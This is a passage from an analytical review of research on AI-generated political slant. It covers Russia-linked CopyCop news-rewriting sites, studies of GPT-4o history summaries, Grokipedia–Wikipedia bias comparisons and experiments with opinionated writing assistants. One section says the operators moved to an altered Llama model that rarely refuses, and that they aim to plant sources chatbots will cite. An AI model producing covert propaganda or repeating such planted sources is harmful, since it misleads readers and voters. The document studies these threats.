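More than 90 articles on a site called GB Geopolitics contained a leftover prompt to rewrite the story "taking a conservative stance against the liberal policies of the Macron administration". All were rewritten from stories by La Croix or TV5Monde, so the operators probably wrote a separate prompt for each source and audience. Another piece of leftover text named Trump, Ron DeSantis, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Russia as positive, and Biden, the war in Ukraine and "big pharma" as negative, which closely matched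 DCWeekly's list of heroes and villains.

The network kept growing after Recorded Future published its findings on May 9, 2024. The operators registered nearly all of 120 new web addresses between May 10 and May 12. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) found 1,041 invented journalists on the new sites. The operators were now taking stories mainly from conservative American outlets such as Breitbart and the *New York Post* and publishing altered versions within 24 hours.

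The new sites also contained fewer traces of the model. One remaining trace was a headline format, "Special Report" followed by a two-digit number, which appeared on more than 250 articles across 58 sites. Different articles about the same event had different numbers, so the numbers were arbitrary. As operators learn to remove such traces, investigators will have to rely more on comparing articles with their sources.

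### How many people read them

It is reasonable to doubt that any of this mattered. None of these investigations reports how many people visited the sites, and a model can write thousands of articles for a site that nobody visits. The figures they give are mostly for social media, and these also support the doubt.

| Content | How it was made | Reported reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim that Ukraine's first lady spent $1.1 million at Cartier, October 2023 | Staged video | More than 20,000 English-language posts |
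| Claim that Zelensky bought King Charles's former home, April 2024 | Probably human-written article | More than 250,000 views of one post in 24 hours |
| Claim that a student died in French police custody, May 2024 | Probably human-written article with a manipulated video | More than 13,000 video views |
| Rewritten news on the new English-language sites, May and June 2024 | Language model | Little or no sharing |
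| 35 US-themed sites registered in January 2025 | Mostly language model | 29 sites neither mentioned on social media nor used for planted stories by September |

Even the stories that spread widely may have done so with little help from the websites. In the Cartier case, a supposed former employee showed a fake receipt in a video. Italian journalists later identified her as a student and salon manager living in Saint Petersburg. After the video appeared, African news sites published the story, including *The Nation* in Nigeria, which listed it with its sponsored content. DCWeekly published its version on October 3. The next day, a post on X that got more than a million views credited *The Nation*, not DCWeekly.

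DCWeekly had no social media accounts of its own, and Linvill and Warren say its contribution to each story is impossible to measure with confidence. Its planted stories also varied in reach, and the researchers' minimum counts of English-language posts for seven of them range from 35 to 40,000.

The rewritten news may have been meant to make the sites look like working newsrooms rather than to go viral. Anyone who followed a link to a planted story would find sports, crime and politics around it. This fits the way the operators left sites running on routine news until they needed one. But nobody has tested whether the routine news made a planted story more believable. An experiment could show people the same false story on a full site and on a nearly empty one.

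The planted stories sometimes reached powerful people. DCWeekly helped to spread a false claim that Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and members of the US Congress repeated it. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) rates the network's stories at three or four on the six-level Breakout Scale, and earlier cases at five. The scale measures how far a story travels, from a single online community up to celebrities and policy-makers, but not whether people believe it. The Cartier story spread mostly among people already inclined to believe it.

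Machine-made content can find an audience elsewhere. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes channels with synthetic narrators, some of which also published leftover suggestions from a language model. YouTube recommends videos to its enormous existing audience, whereas a new website has to attract its own visitors. The Wire by Acutus, a commercial attempt at a slanted news site, also failed. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) concludes that it mainly embarrassed the organizations it was promoting.

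### Self-hosted models and closed accounts

By September 2025, CopyCop had added more than 300 websites in a year and was publishing in new languages, including Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. Its operators had probably stopped using OpenAI's models. Recorded Future believes they now run their own copies of the open model Llama 3, which other people have altered to rarely refuse requests. According to *The Washington Post* and the US Treasury, Russian military intelligence helped pay for the servers.

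The evidence for the switch is fairly strong. Dougan told a meeting in Moscow in January 2025 that Western models were poor at promoting Russian news, and he mentioned using an "uncensored" version of Llama. A later television interview showed a program on his screen that runs models locally. The exact version is less certain. Recorded Future narrowed it to two popular candidates, partly because leftover text on one site gave the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023, though models often get that date wrong.

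An altered model would avoid the refusals that DCWeekly's operators had met, but it may also be worse at following instructions. Several CopyCop articles from 2025 contain confused replies about how to format the text, and one includes a request for clarification. A neutral tone also does not make an article reliable. The site Silver City News published an "exclusive" about a supposedly leaked NATO report on a coming Russian attack, with a leftover note from the model that described the tone as "objective and factual".

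Running their own model also protects the operators from account closures, which are the main thing an AI company can do about this kind of misuse. OpenAI has closed accounts belonging to several other Russian operations:

- OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes people who came back after OpenAI had exposed them a year earlier, and who also used other companies' tools to make videos.
- OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, reports a ban on accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian media network. OpenAI describes the operation as a content farm.
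- OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, covers accounts that promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed group of experts based in Israel. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, compares its method to building something credible and filling it with content, much as DCWeekly's operators had done.

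These bans show that some operators still preferred a commercial model in 2026. They cover only part of the activity, because a company can see how people use its own service but not how they use a downloaded model.

CopyCop was still active before the US elections of November 2026. Under its other name, Storm-1516, it spread fake claims about three Senate Democrats, according to YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026). Russian campaigns have also increasingly used the names of real outlets. A fake report with the Euronews logo can look credible without thousands of routine articles around it. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports that this tactic grew by 850 percent in a year. NewsGuard counted 906 such reports under 163 news brands between March 2023 and September 2026, according to Novaknown's *Russia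 Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026).

### Chatbots as a route to readers

A website with few human visitors can still influence people if a chatbot uses it as a source. Recorded Future says that Russian influence operators, including Dougan, have stated this aim. A chatbot might also treat a false story as well supported, because the story can appear on several CopyCop sites and in foreign newspapers at once.

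GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested the general risk, though not CopyCop specifically. The researchers deliberately asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about subjects that mainstream outlets had hardly covered. About 70 percent of each model's 128 answers contained contested or false claims from sites that the Kremlin directs or that share its line. The rate would probably be much lower for ordinary questions about the news, where a chatbot has better reporting to draw on.

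## AI-written history summaries and encyclopedia articles compared with Wikipedia

CopyCop's operators told a model which side to take. Someone who asks a chatbot about an old strike gives no such instruction, but the answer may still be slanted, because training affects a model's wording and emphasis. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested both cases on readers in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They compared Wikipedia's account of two events with summaries by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They asked the model to slant some of the summaries and gave no such instruction for the others.

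### Four versions of two events

The 1,912 participants were American adults who roughly matched the population in age, education, income and politics. Each read about two events. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when about 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was a 1968 campaign by the Third World Liberation Front, a coalition of student groups, for university courses on the histories of students of colour. The campaign led to the first Ethnic Studies departments.

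The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of both texts:

- **Wikipedia:** the articles, lightly edited to match the length of the other texts
- **Default:** a GPT-4o summary, with the model told to act as a historian and teacher
- **Liberal:** a GPT-4o summary, with the model given liberal opinions
- **Conservative:** a GPT-4o summary, with the model given conservative opinions

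*Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), which appears to report on the same experiment, explains how the last two worked. The researchers took questions about major political issues from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, and paired them with the answers a liberal or a conservative would give. They gave these to GPT-4o as its system message, the standing instructions a model reads before a user's request, and GPT-4o then wrote the summary. They used the same liberal or conservative system message for both events, so it contained a general political outlook and nothing specific to the strike or the protests.

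After each text, participants gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them across the two events.

| Version | Mean opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Standardized effect (*d*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
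| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| Default | 3.57 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Liberal | 3.67 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Shu and colleagues describe the default result as a shift from a moderate stance to a somewhat liberal one, which makes it sound larger than it is. The description changes only because 3.5 lies between the two means. A difference of 0.10 is equivalent to one reader in ten moving one step along the scale.

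They also conclude that latent slant affects opinions about as much as prompted slant does. The default version did have about the same effect as the conservative version, but it had only half the effect of the liberal one.

### Results by readers' own politics

The liberal summaries made opinions significantly more liberal in all three groups, by 0.205 points among liberals, 0.177 among moderates and 0.190 among conservatives. The conservative summaries had a significant effect only on conservatives (−0.173). The default summaries had no significant effect in any group.

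The study found an effect of the default summaries overall but not in any group, possibly because the groups were small. With about 478 people per version, the study had a little under a 60 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.14. In a group a third of that size, the chance falls to about 25 percent. However, a Bayesian analysis, which can provide evidence that an effect is absent, gave moderate support for no effect of the default summaries in each group. That fits poorly with a real average effect, which would require an effect on at least some readers. The default effect is plausible but needs a larger replication.

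The same analysis strongly supported the conclusion that the conservative summaries had no effect on liberals. Resistance to texts that contradict one's politics doesn't explain this, because conservatives didn't resist the liberal summaries. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instructions may have conflicted with GPT-4o's own leaning. In further tests, the model's default summaries of many similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, also tended to have a liberal framing, even when the researchers removed the instruction to act as a historian. They did not measure how readers responded to these further summaries.

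### What else differed between the texts

The summaries differed in more than their evaluative words. GPT-4o's had shorter sentences than Wikipedia's and scored as easier to read, and an easier text might change opinions because people take in more of it. The writers could also choose different facts. So we can't use the gap between the default and Wikipedia versions to isolate the effect of a loaded adjective or verb.

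Comparing the liberal and conservative versions avoids some of this, because the same model wrote both. Their readers' opinions differed by 0.31 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations. This is better evidence that slant of some kind affects opinion, though the two versions could still differ in facts and arguments as well as wording.

Shu and colleagues describe the AI summaries as factually accurate. Karell and colleagues describe one relevant check. They gave ChatGPT all the versions of a text and had it write six multiple-choice questions that a reader of any version could answer, then checked the questions and summaries by hand and kept three questions. This shows that the versions shared certain facts. It is weaker evidence that every other statement was accurate, and one version could still include a fact that another leaves out.

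The study also had no group that read nothing, so we can't tell whether the default summaries made people more liberal or the Wikipedia articles made them more conservative. Karell and colleagues say they do not regard Wikipedia, or any other source, as unbiased. They chose it because people use it to look up history.

The researchers deliberately chose events that few participants would know much about. For many people, the summary was probably the first account they had read. Readers would have much firmer views on the September 11 attacks. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), an experiment with biased AI search answers, also uses a lesser-known subject, ranked-choice voting, so neither study shows whether AI-written text changes firmly held views.

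Participants read two texts per version and gave their opinions immediately afterwards. They did not choose the subject or talk to a chatbot, although a reader might assume they did from the headline of Dolan (2026), *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*.

### What readers learned

The same texts had a much clearer effect on what people remembered. Karell and colleagues found that readers of the default AI summaries answered more factual questions correctly than Wikipedia readers (*d* = 0.48). If scores followed a bell curve, the average reader of the AI summaries would score higher than about 68 percent of Wikipedia readers. This effect is more than three times as large as the default summaries' effect on opinion.

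An earlier experiment with 193 people also gave a *d* of 0.48. It compared a GPT-4o summary of the Seattle strike with a blog post by University of Washington experts. That comparison favoured the model, because the researchers had given GPT-4o the test questions and answers and told it to cover them. In the larger experiment, they wrote the questions after the texts, which removed most of this advantage.

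Telling people a model had written the summary made no reliable difference to their scores. The gains appeared across levels of income, education and digital literacy. Among the 115 Black participants, the estimate was positive but too uncertain to show a benefit.

Readers of the liberal and conservative summaries also remembered more than Wikipedia's readers, and those who read the conservative version remembered slightly more than readers of the other two AI versions. A teacher or employer who tested only people's knowledge of the facts would therefore find nothing wrong with a slanted summary. The gains most likely came from the AI summaries being easier to read, but Karell and colleagues had too few texts to test that.

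### Grokipedia and the case against Wikipedia

Shu and colleagues measured unrequested slant in summaries a few paragraphs long. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has used its model Grok to write a whole encyclopedia, Grokipedia, which launched on October 27, 2025, with about 885,000 articles. By August 2026 the site listed more than six million, according to *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026).

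xAI presents the project as a correction. Its stated aim is to "purge out the propaganda" and publish truthful entries, as Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) report in *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*. Musk had complained about Wikipedia for some time. Quartz's *Grokipedia versus Wikipedia* quotes his call in December 2024 to stop donating to "Wokepedia" until it restored balance to its editing.

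There is some evidence that Wikipedia leans left. Mohammadi and Yasseri cite research that found its early political articles had a modest left-leaning slant, which faded over time. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, cite a 2024 analysis that found a mild to moderate tendency for Wikipedia articles to describe public figures on the right more negatively than those on the left. They also mention the argument that Wikipedia's editors are too alike, since many are young, white, Western men.

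Musk objects to the sources that Wikipedia's neutrality policy tells editors to follow. If Wikipedia treats established news organizations as reliable and those organizations lean left, an editor can follow the policy and still write a slanted article.

DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, quotes a count by Alexios Mantzarlis in which nearly 22 percent of a set of Grokipedia articles relied on "blacklisted" sources, compared with 2.0 percent on Wikipedia. This count is hard to interpret because the blacklist is Wikipedia's own, and someone who thinks Wikipedia excludes the wrong sources would expect this result. Judging the sources one by one is more informative. DiResta found that Grokipedia's article on vaccines and autism gave prominence to people with retracted papers, which is a failure by almost any standard.

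### 1,394 politicians and four model judges

Vlahos and colleagues compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 people who had served in the governments of 145 countries. They collected the articles in March 2026 and had Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5 each rate every article. The prompt's definition of neutrality came largely from Wikipedia's policy. Each model chose one of five labels, which the researchers scored from −2 (strongly biased against the person) to +2 (strongly biased in favour), with 0 for neutral.

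The researchers measured politicians' ideology with an existing dataset rather than asking the models to rate it. In that dataset, political scientists had scored parties on nine dimensions, such as economic policy, immigration and LGBT equality, and the researchers gave each politician their party's scores. This avoids having one model define the categories used to measure another model's bias, but it treats a party's moderates and radicals alike.

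The judges labelled 39 percent of Grokipedia's articles as biased in either direction, compared with 29.7 percent of Wikipedia's. Vlahos and colleagues estimated how the ratings changed with each of the nine dimensions, holding the other eight constant, to see whom the bias favoured. The table shows the change in rating when a politician's party is one standard deviation higher on a dimension. It omits secularism and opposition to patronage, which had no significant effect on either site's ratings.

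| Party position | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economically right-wing | +0.221 | −0.005 (not significant) |
| Committed to democratic pluralism | +0.119 | +0.038 (not significant) |
| For LGBT equality | −0.095 | +0.077 |
| Avoids populist rhetoric | −0.066 | −0.025 (not significant) |
| For women's equality at work | −0.050 | +0.005 (not significant) |
| Culturally inclusive | −0.047 | −0.024 (not significant) |
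| Open to immigration | +0.026 (not significant) | +0.036 |

For a politician from a party with average scores on every measure, Grokipedia's article was 0.165 points more favourable than Wikipedia's. For a party one standard deviation further right on economics, the gap was 0.226 points larger, at 0.39. Party ideology explained 22 percent of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6 percent in Wikipedia's.

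These figures partly support both sides of the argument. Wikipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from socially liberal parties, as its critics say. The study detected no lean in Wikipedia on economics, where Grokipedia's lean was strongest. Grokipedia was also more favourable to politicians from parties strongly committed to democratic norms, so its pattern is more mixed than a simple rightward slant.

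### How far to trust the judges

The judges differed greatly in strictness. The average ratings below come from combining the coefficients that Vlahos and colleagues published.

| Judge | Rated neutral: Grokipedia | Rated neutral: Wikipedia | Average rating: Grokipedia | Average rating: Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4 | 65.6% | 70.0% | 0.12 | −0.04 |
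| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% | 0.08 | −0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.1% | 89.7% | 0.03 | −0.05 |

The ratings depended more on which model judged the articles than on which encyclopedia they came from. Claude and DeepSeek differed by half a point on the same Grokipedia articles, while no judge rated the two encyclopedias more than 0.28 points apart. On average, the judges called Wikipedia's articles neutral 9.2 percentage points more often than Grokipedia's. Claude accounts for over half of that difference, and without it the average falls to 5.8 points. Vlahos and colleagues conclude that both encyclopedias portray politicians favourably overall. For Wikipedia, this conclusion depends entirely on Claude's ratings, since the other three judges rated its average article slightly unfavourable.

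All four models gave the same label to only 24 percent of the articles. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.40. Outright contradictions were rare, though, and the models' ratings were within one point of each other 88 percent of the time.

The strongest reason to trust the comparison is that each judge rated two articles about the same person. A model biased against right-wing politicians might rate any even-handed article about one as too favorable. It would probably do this for both sites' articles, so most of the error would cancel out when the researchers subtracted one rating from the other.

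If the judge models preferred Wikipedia's style, that bias would not cancel out. They were probably trained on Wikipedia, so they may have learned to treat text that sounds like Wikipedia as neutral. When the researchers removed the definition of neutrality from the prompt for 100 article pairs, 86 percent of the labels stayed the same. This shows that the definition wasn't responsible for the result, but it doesn't rule out a preference the models had already learned.

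Vlahos and colleagues argue that the slant must be in the articles and not in the judges, largely because even Grok rated Grokipedia as more biased than Wikipedia. The argument is weaker than it looks, because Grok may share the other models' preference for Wikipedia's style. The difference was also small, with an average distance from neutral of 0.42 points for Grokipedia and 0.38 for Wikipedia in Grok's ratings.

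Nobody has checked these ratings against human readers. In a test by Ashkinaze and colleagues, older models were barely better than chance at identifying sentences that Wikipedia editors considered biased. Newer models that read a whole article may do much better, but that also needs testing. For now, the direction of the result is more reliable than the percentages.

### Evidence from sources and sentences

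Other researchers have compared the two sites without using a chatbot to judge them. Mohammadi and Yasseri matched 17,790 of Wikipedia's most-edited articles with Grokipedia's versions from November 2025. The pairs fell into two distinct groups. In 34 percent of them, Grokipedia's article closely resembled Wikipedia's, and the politics of the cited news outlets hardly changed. In the other 66 percent, the articles diverged, and Grokipedia's news outlets were further right on average than Wikipedia's. But most of the news outlets Grokipedia cited in these articles still leaned left, and many individual articles moved left.

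The rightward shift was largest in articles on religion, history, and literature and art. This measure reflects the general political reputation of the cited outlets, so it can't show whether a particular article is slanted. For example, an editor can cite a left-leaning newspaper for an election result without slanting the article.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Epistemic Substitution*, looked at the type of source instead. Grokipedia cited proportionally fewer academic and news sources than Wikipedia and more of every other kind, both in the most-revised articles and in 200 articles on core subjects that they collected in September 2026. Among those 200, Grokipedia had the lower academic share in 88 percent of the pairs.

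*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) contains the clearest example of added opinion. Wikipedia reports that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a bill in April 2019 banning abortions after a fetal heartbeat is detected. Grokipedia opens its version of the sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The description fits DeWine's record, but "pro-life" is the term one side of the abortion debate prefers, so using it is framing bias as Recasens and colleagues define it.

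Koch and Posztos used a classifier to estimate, for each sentence, the probability that its author supports conservatives and the probability that its author supports liberals. They measured an article's lean as its average conservative probability minus its average liberal probability. In February 2026, Grokipedia's biography was further right than Wikipedia's for 89 percent of 572 Republicans, by an average of 0.126. For 590 Democrats, the average difference was very close to zero.

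They then linked 1,022 politicians to DW-NOMINATE, a score based on votes in Congress that runs from about −1 for the most liberal members to 1 for the most conservative. The difference between the two sites followed a straight line:

shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × (DW-NOMINATE score)

A conservative with a score of 0.5 therefore moves 0.18 to the right on Grokipedia, and a liberal with a score of −0.5 moves 0.05 to the left. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum instead of favouring a party. It does stretch the spectrum, but unevenly, because the 0.067 offset adds a rightward shift for everyone. Democrats with scores between about −0.3 and 0 also move right, which is why the average shift for Democrats is near zero. The zero point of DW-NOMINATE is not necessarily the political centre, so we shouldn't read too much into the exact size of the offset.

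A more serious weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is that the classifier can't distinguish an author who supports a politician's positions from one who merely describes them. It gave the Grokipedia sentence about DeWine a 99.99996 percent probability of having a conservative author, although a careful liberal could have written it. If Grokipedia simply says more about each politician's views, the measured spectrum would widen without any added praise. But the pattern holds among the third of pairs closest in length, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

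Earlier work also found more praise in some AI-written articles. Vlahos and colleagues describe a comparison of 395 article introductions in which Grokipedia's framing mostly resembled Wikipedia's, except on American politics, where Grokipedia was more laudatory and put less emphasis on conflict.

### What would show that the slant is deliberate

DCWeekly's operators left their instructions in published articles, but xAI has not published the prompts it uses for Grokipedia, so researchers have had to rely on the articles themselves. In an earlier version of *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025) suggested that the concentration of rightward shifts in contested subjects might reflect a decision by Grokipedia's creators. They added that nobody could check this without the prompts, and they dropped the suggestion from the 2026 version.

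A latent slant would also be most visible on contested subjects, since other subjects leave little room for political opinion. GPT-4o's liberal framing of strikes and protests shows that a model can have a political slant on such subjects by default. Karell says in Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) that the companies that develop these models can shape people's opinions. The experiment gives some support for this claim, but it does not show whether any company intends to do so.

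Koch and Posztos tested whether Grokipedia intentionally favours politicians whom Musk supports. They compared 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000 with 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. The rightward shift was 0.172 for the first group and 0.156 for the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few politicians, the test can rule out only a large extra shift for the backed candidates, about half the size of the shift other Republicans already receive. They also found that Grokipedia hadn't edited the backed candidates' articles more often during the campaign. This is weak evidence about the 2026 election, because the site appears to have stopped making edits on April 24, more than six months before the vote.

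A better test would be to give Grok the same sources and a plain request for an encyclopedia article, then compare the result with Grokipedia's. If Grokipedia's article leaned much further, its instructions or its choice of sources would be the likely cause. Researchers could also give the task to other companies' models. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may be writing about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters, and other models might do this too.

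DiResta and Robertson found that Grokipedia's edit log is unreliable, which makes it harder to tell whether xAI intervened in particular articles. After an apparent mass rewrite on March 14, 2026, the log listed many previously accepted suggestions as rejected, although some of those changes were still in the text.

xAI's intent is in one sense already public, since the company said it wanted an encyclopedia that departs from Wikipedia's view of politics. A rightward difference from Wikipedia could be a fair correction if Wikipedia leaned left, or a new slant if it didn't. The prompts would show what xAI asked for, but people would still have to decide whether the articles are fair.

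### Grokipedia's readers

No published experiment appears to have tested whether Grokipedia changes its readers' views. Yasseri and Mohammadi called for research on how readers judge its credibility. Tech Policy Press' *Grokipedia Won’t Destroy Knowledge But It Might Divide Us More* argues that researchers should first find out who uses the site. If most of its readers already agree with it, a survey would show that they hold conservative views even if the articles had not changed those views.

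Grokipedia's audience is hard to measure. DiResta and Robertson cite an estimate of 6.7 million visits in June 2026. The site's own counter shows more than 83 million views since October 2025 for the Barack Obama article alone, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate unless the counter includes automated requests. Many people may encounter Grokipedia only through a chatbot. An analysis published in March 2026 found about 356,000 citations of it in AI systems' answers, compared with roughly 25 million for Wikipedia.

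Shu and colleagues' results are the closest available evidence, but they may not apply to Grokipedia. Their AI summaries were short and easier to read than Wikipedia, while Grokipedia's articles on politicians averaged about 6,500 words in Vlahos and colleagues' sample. Mohammadi and Yasseri found that the Grokipedia articles that diverge from Wikipedia's require about 17 years of schooling to read comfortably, compared with 11 for Wikipedia's. Few visitors probably finish Grokipedia's articles, so the opening paragraphs may influence readers most.

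An experiment could randomly assign people to read either Wikipedia's or Grokipedia's article on the same politician and then ask what they think of that person. A third group could read the Grokipedia article with only phrases such as "A longstanding pro-life advocate" removed. Comparing the two Grokipedia groups would measure the effect of those phrases, which none of the studies of AI summaries or encyclopedias has isolated.

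## Writing assistants that suggest one side's opinion

Unlike an AI-written encyclopedia, which gives readers a finished text, a writing assistant suggests wording while its user is still deciding what to say, so any slant can end up in a post or email under the user's own name. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that began research on whether a slanted assistant also changes what its users think.

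The study's participants were 1,506 American adults recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. They were asked to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, on a page that looked like a Reddit discussion. Of these, 507 were randomly assigned to write alone, 508 to write with an assistant whose suggestions favoured social media, and 491 to write with one whose suggestions criticized it.

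### How the assistant got its opinion

The assistant used GPT-3 (text-davinci-002). When a participant stopped typing for three-quarters of a second, the page sent the text so far to the model, preceded by a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good for society, or why it is bad. About 1.5 seconds after the pause began, a suggestion of at least two sentences started to appear in grey, letter by letter. Participants could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for a different suggestion, or keep typing.

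One hidden instruction wasn't enough, because GPT-3 tended to continue a participant's argument if it strongly favored the other side. The researchers inserted a second instruction just before the participant's last sentence, asking for one more sentence on why social media is good or bad. They also tried fine-tuning, but it produced the intended opinion less consistently.

Raters judged that 86 percent of the complete sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended side, compared with 62 percent of the suggestions that finished a sentence the participant had begun.

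### Effects on the posts and on their writers

Another 500 people labelled the sentences in the finished posts as saying that social media is good, bad, both or neither. Among people who wrote alone, 28 percent of sentences said it was good and 38 percent said it was bad. Jakesch and colleagues report that the favourable assistant made people 2.04 times more likely to argue that social media is good, and the critical one made them 2.0 times more likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are probably ratios of odds, not of percentages. If so, "good" sentences rose from 28 to about 44 percent and "bad" ones from 38 to about 55 percent. The standardized effect on the posts was about 0.5 in each direction.

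The effect on the writers' own views was smaller. In a survey after the task, 35 percent of those who had written alone said social media is good for society, compared with 45 percent of those who had used the favourable assistant (*d* = 0.22). The critical assistant moved answers the other way (*d* = 0.19). Slanted history summaries had effects of similar size on readers.

Merely having an assistant can't explain the result, even though the comparison group had none, because having one should have moved both groups of users' views in the same direction.

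A more serious weakness is that the researchers didn't ask participants for their views beforehand, because they worried that people would then stick to their first answer. Instead, they asked at the end what participants had thought before the task, and the assistant had apparently shifted those answers too, by 0.14 standard deviations. Perhaps people misremembered their earlier views to fit their new ones. The groups may also have differed slightly from the start, although random groups of about 500 would rarely differ by that much.

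### Who noticed the slant

When the assistant's suggestions matched participants' opinions, only 10 percent of participants disagreed that the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". When the suggestions contradicted their opinions, 30 percent disagreed, but more than half still agreed.

The question is not ideal, because a suggestion can be reasonable without being balanced. Participants also had little evidence for judging balance. Someone who has just written about keeping in touch with relatives would expect even a neutral assistant to suggest another benefit next.

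Only a minority of participants thought the assistant had affected them. About 34 percent of those who shared its opinion said it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about 20 percent of those who didn't, even though it had the most room to change the second group's minds.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just used a similar assistant, replaying each person's writing session during the interview. One called the suggestions "skewed in its agenda" and argued against them. Another said they had not been influenced, because they had turned down some of the suggestions. Most felt in control because they could reject suggestions, although they could not choose which arguments the assistant offered.

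### Later experiments on five political topics

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026, under the title *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. Four of the five researchers from the 2023 study also worked on this one, so it is a replication by largely the same team.

| | 2023 | 2026, first experiment | 2026, second experiment |
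| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 1,506 | 1,485 | 1,097 |
| Topic | Social media | Standardized tests in education | Death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking |
| Model | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Side suggested | For or against | For | Liberal or conservative, depending on the topic |
| Compared with | Writing alone | Writing alone, or reading a list of the arguments first | Writing alone, and each person's own views weeks earlier |
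| Warning about bias | None | None | Before or after writing, for some participants |

In the first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), people who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. If answers had a standard deviation of between 1 and 1.5 points, the effect size (*d*) would be roughly 0.3 to 0.5, larger than in 2023. The topics differ, so the larger effect doesn't show that newer models are more persuasive.

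The second experiment fixed the main weakness of the 2023 study by recording people's views weeks before they wrote. Those who used the assistant moved toward the opinion it suggested, while those who wrote alone did not.

Roughly three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In one example from the article, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. This suggestion argues openly and gives a reason, rather than relying on a loaded adjective or verb. These experiments therefore show the effect of supplying one side's arguments, but provide little evidence about subjective wording alone.

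### Self-persuasion and the other explanations

The researchers suspect that people adjust their views to match what they have written, which psychologists call self-persuasion. It could happen in several ways. People may feel uncomfortable that their essay differs from their opinion, and change the opinion to match (cognitive dissonance). People without a firm view may infer one from what they wrote (self-perception). Or writing about one side may make that side's arguments come to mind more easily (biased scanning). Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to tell these explanations apart.

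There is evidence that writing can change the writer's views without AI. *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025) reports an experiment in which people argued for their own side or the opposite one. Writing for the opposite side had larger effects than writing for one's own, and part of the change in stated positions remained two to six weeks later. How well people argued did not predict how much they changed. However, people arguing for the other side also have to learn or recall its arguments, so the result may be due as much to information as to writing.

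A simpler explanation is that the suggestions contained good arguments that people hadn't considered. The best test of this comes from the first 2026 experiment, in which one group read a list of the model's arguments before writing alone. The list had less effect than the assistant, so something about receiving suggestions while writing adds to the effect of the arguments.

Self-persuasion may not explain the difference. Text that appears at the cursor is harder to ignore than a list, which people can skim. One of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees complained, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." People who read the list also went on to write an essay, so they too could have persuaded themselves. A cleaner test would show some people a replay of another participant's session, with the same suggestions at the same moments, without asking them to write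 anything.

Jakesch and colleagues give another reason to doubt that information explains the whole effect. Convincing arguments should change a person's mind gradually, but the posts leaned toward the assistant's side from the first sentence. This is weak evidence, because the first suggestion could already contain a convincing argument. Some interviewees did describe learning from the assistant. One said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech on their own, and another said a suggestion had "kinda convinced" them that the disadvantages were greater.

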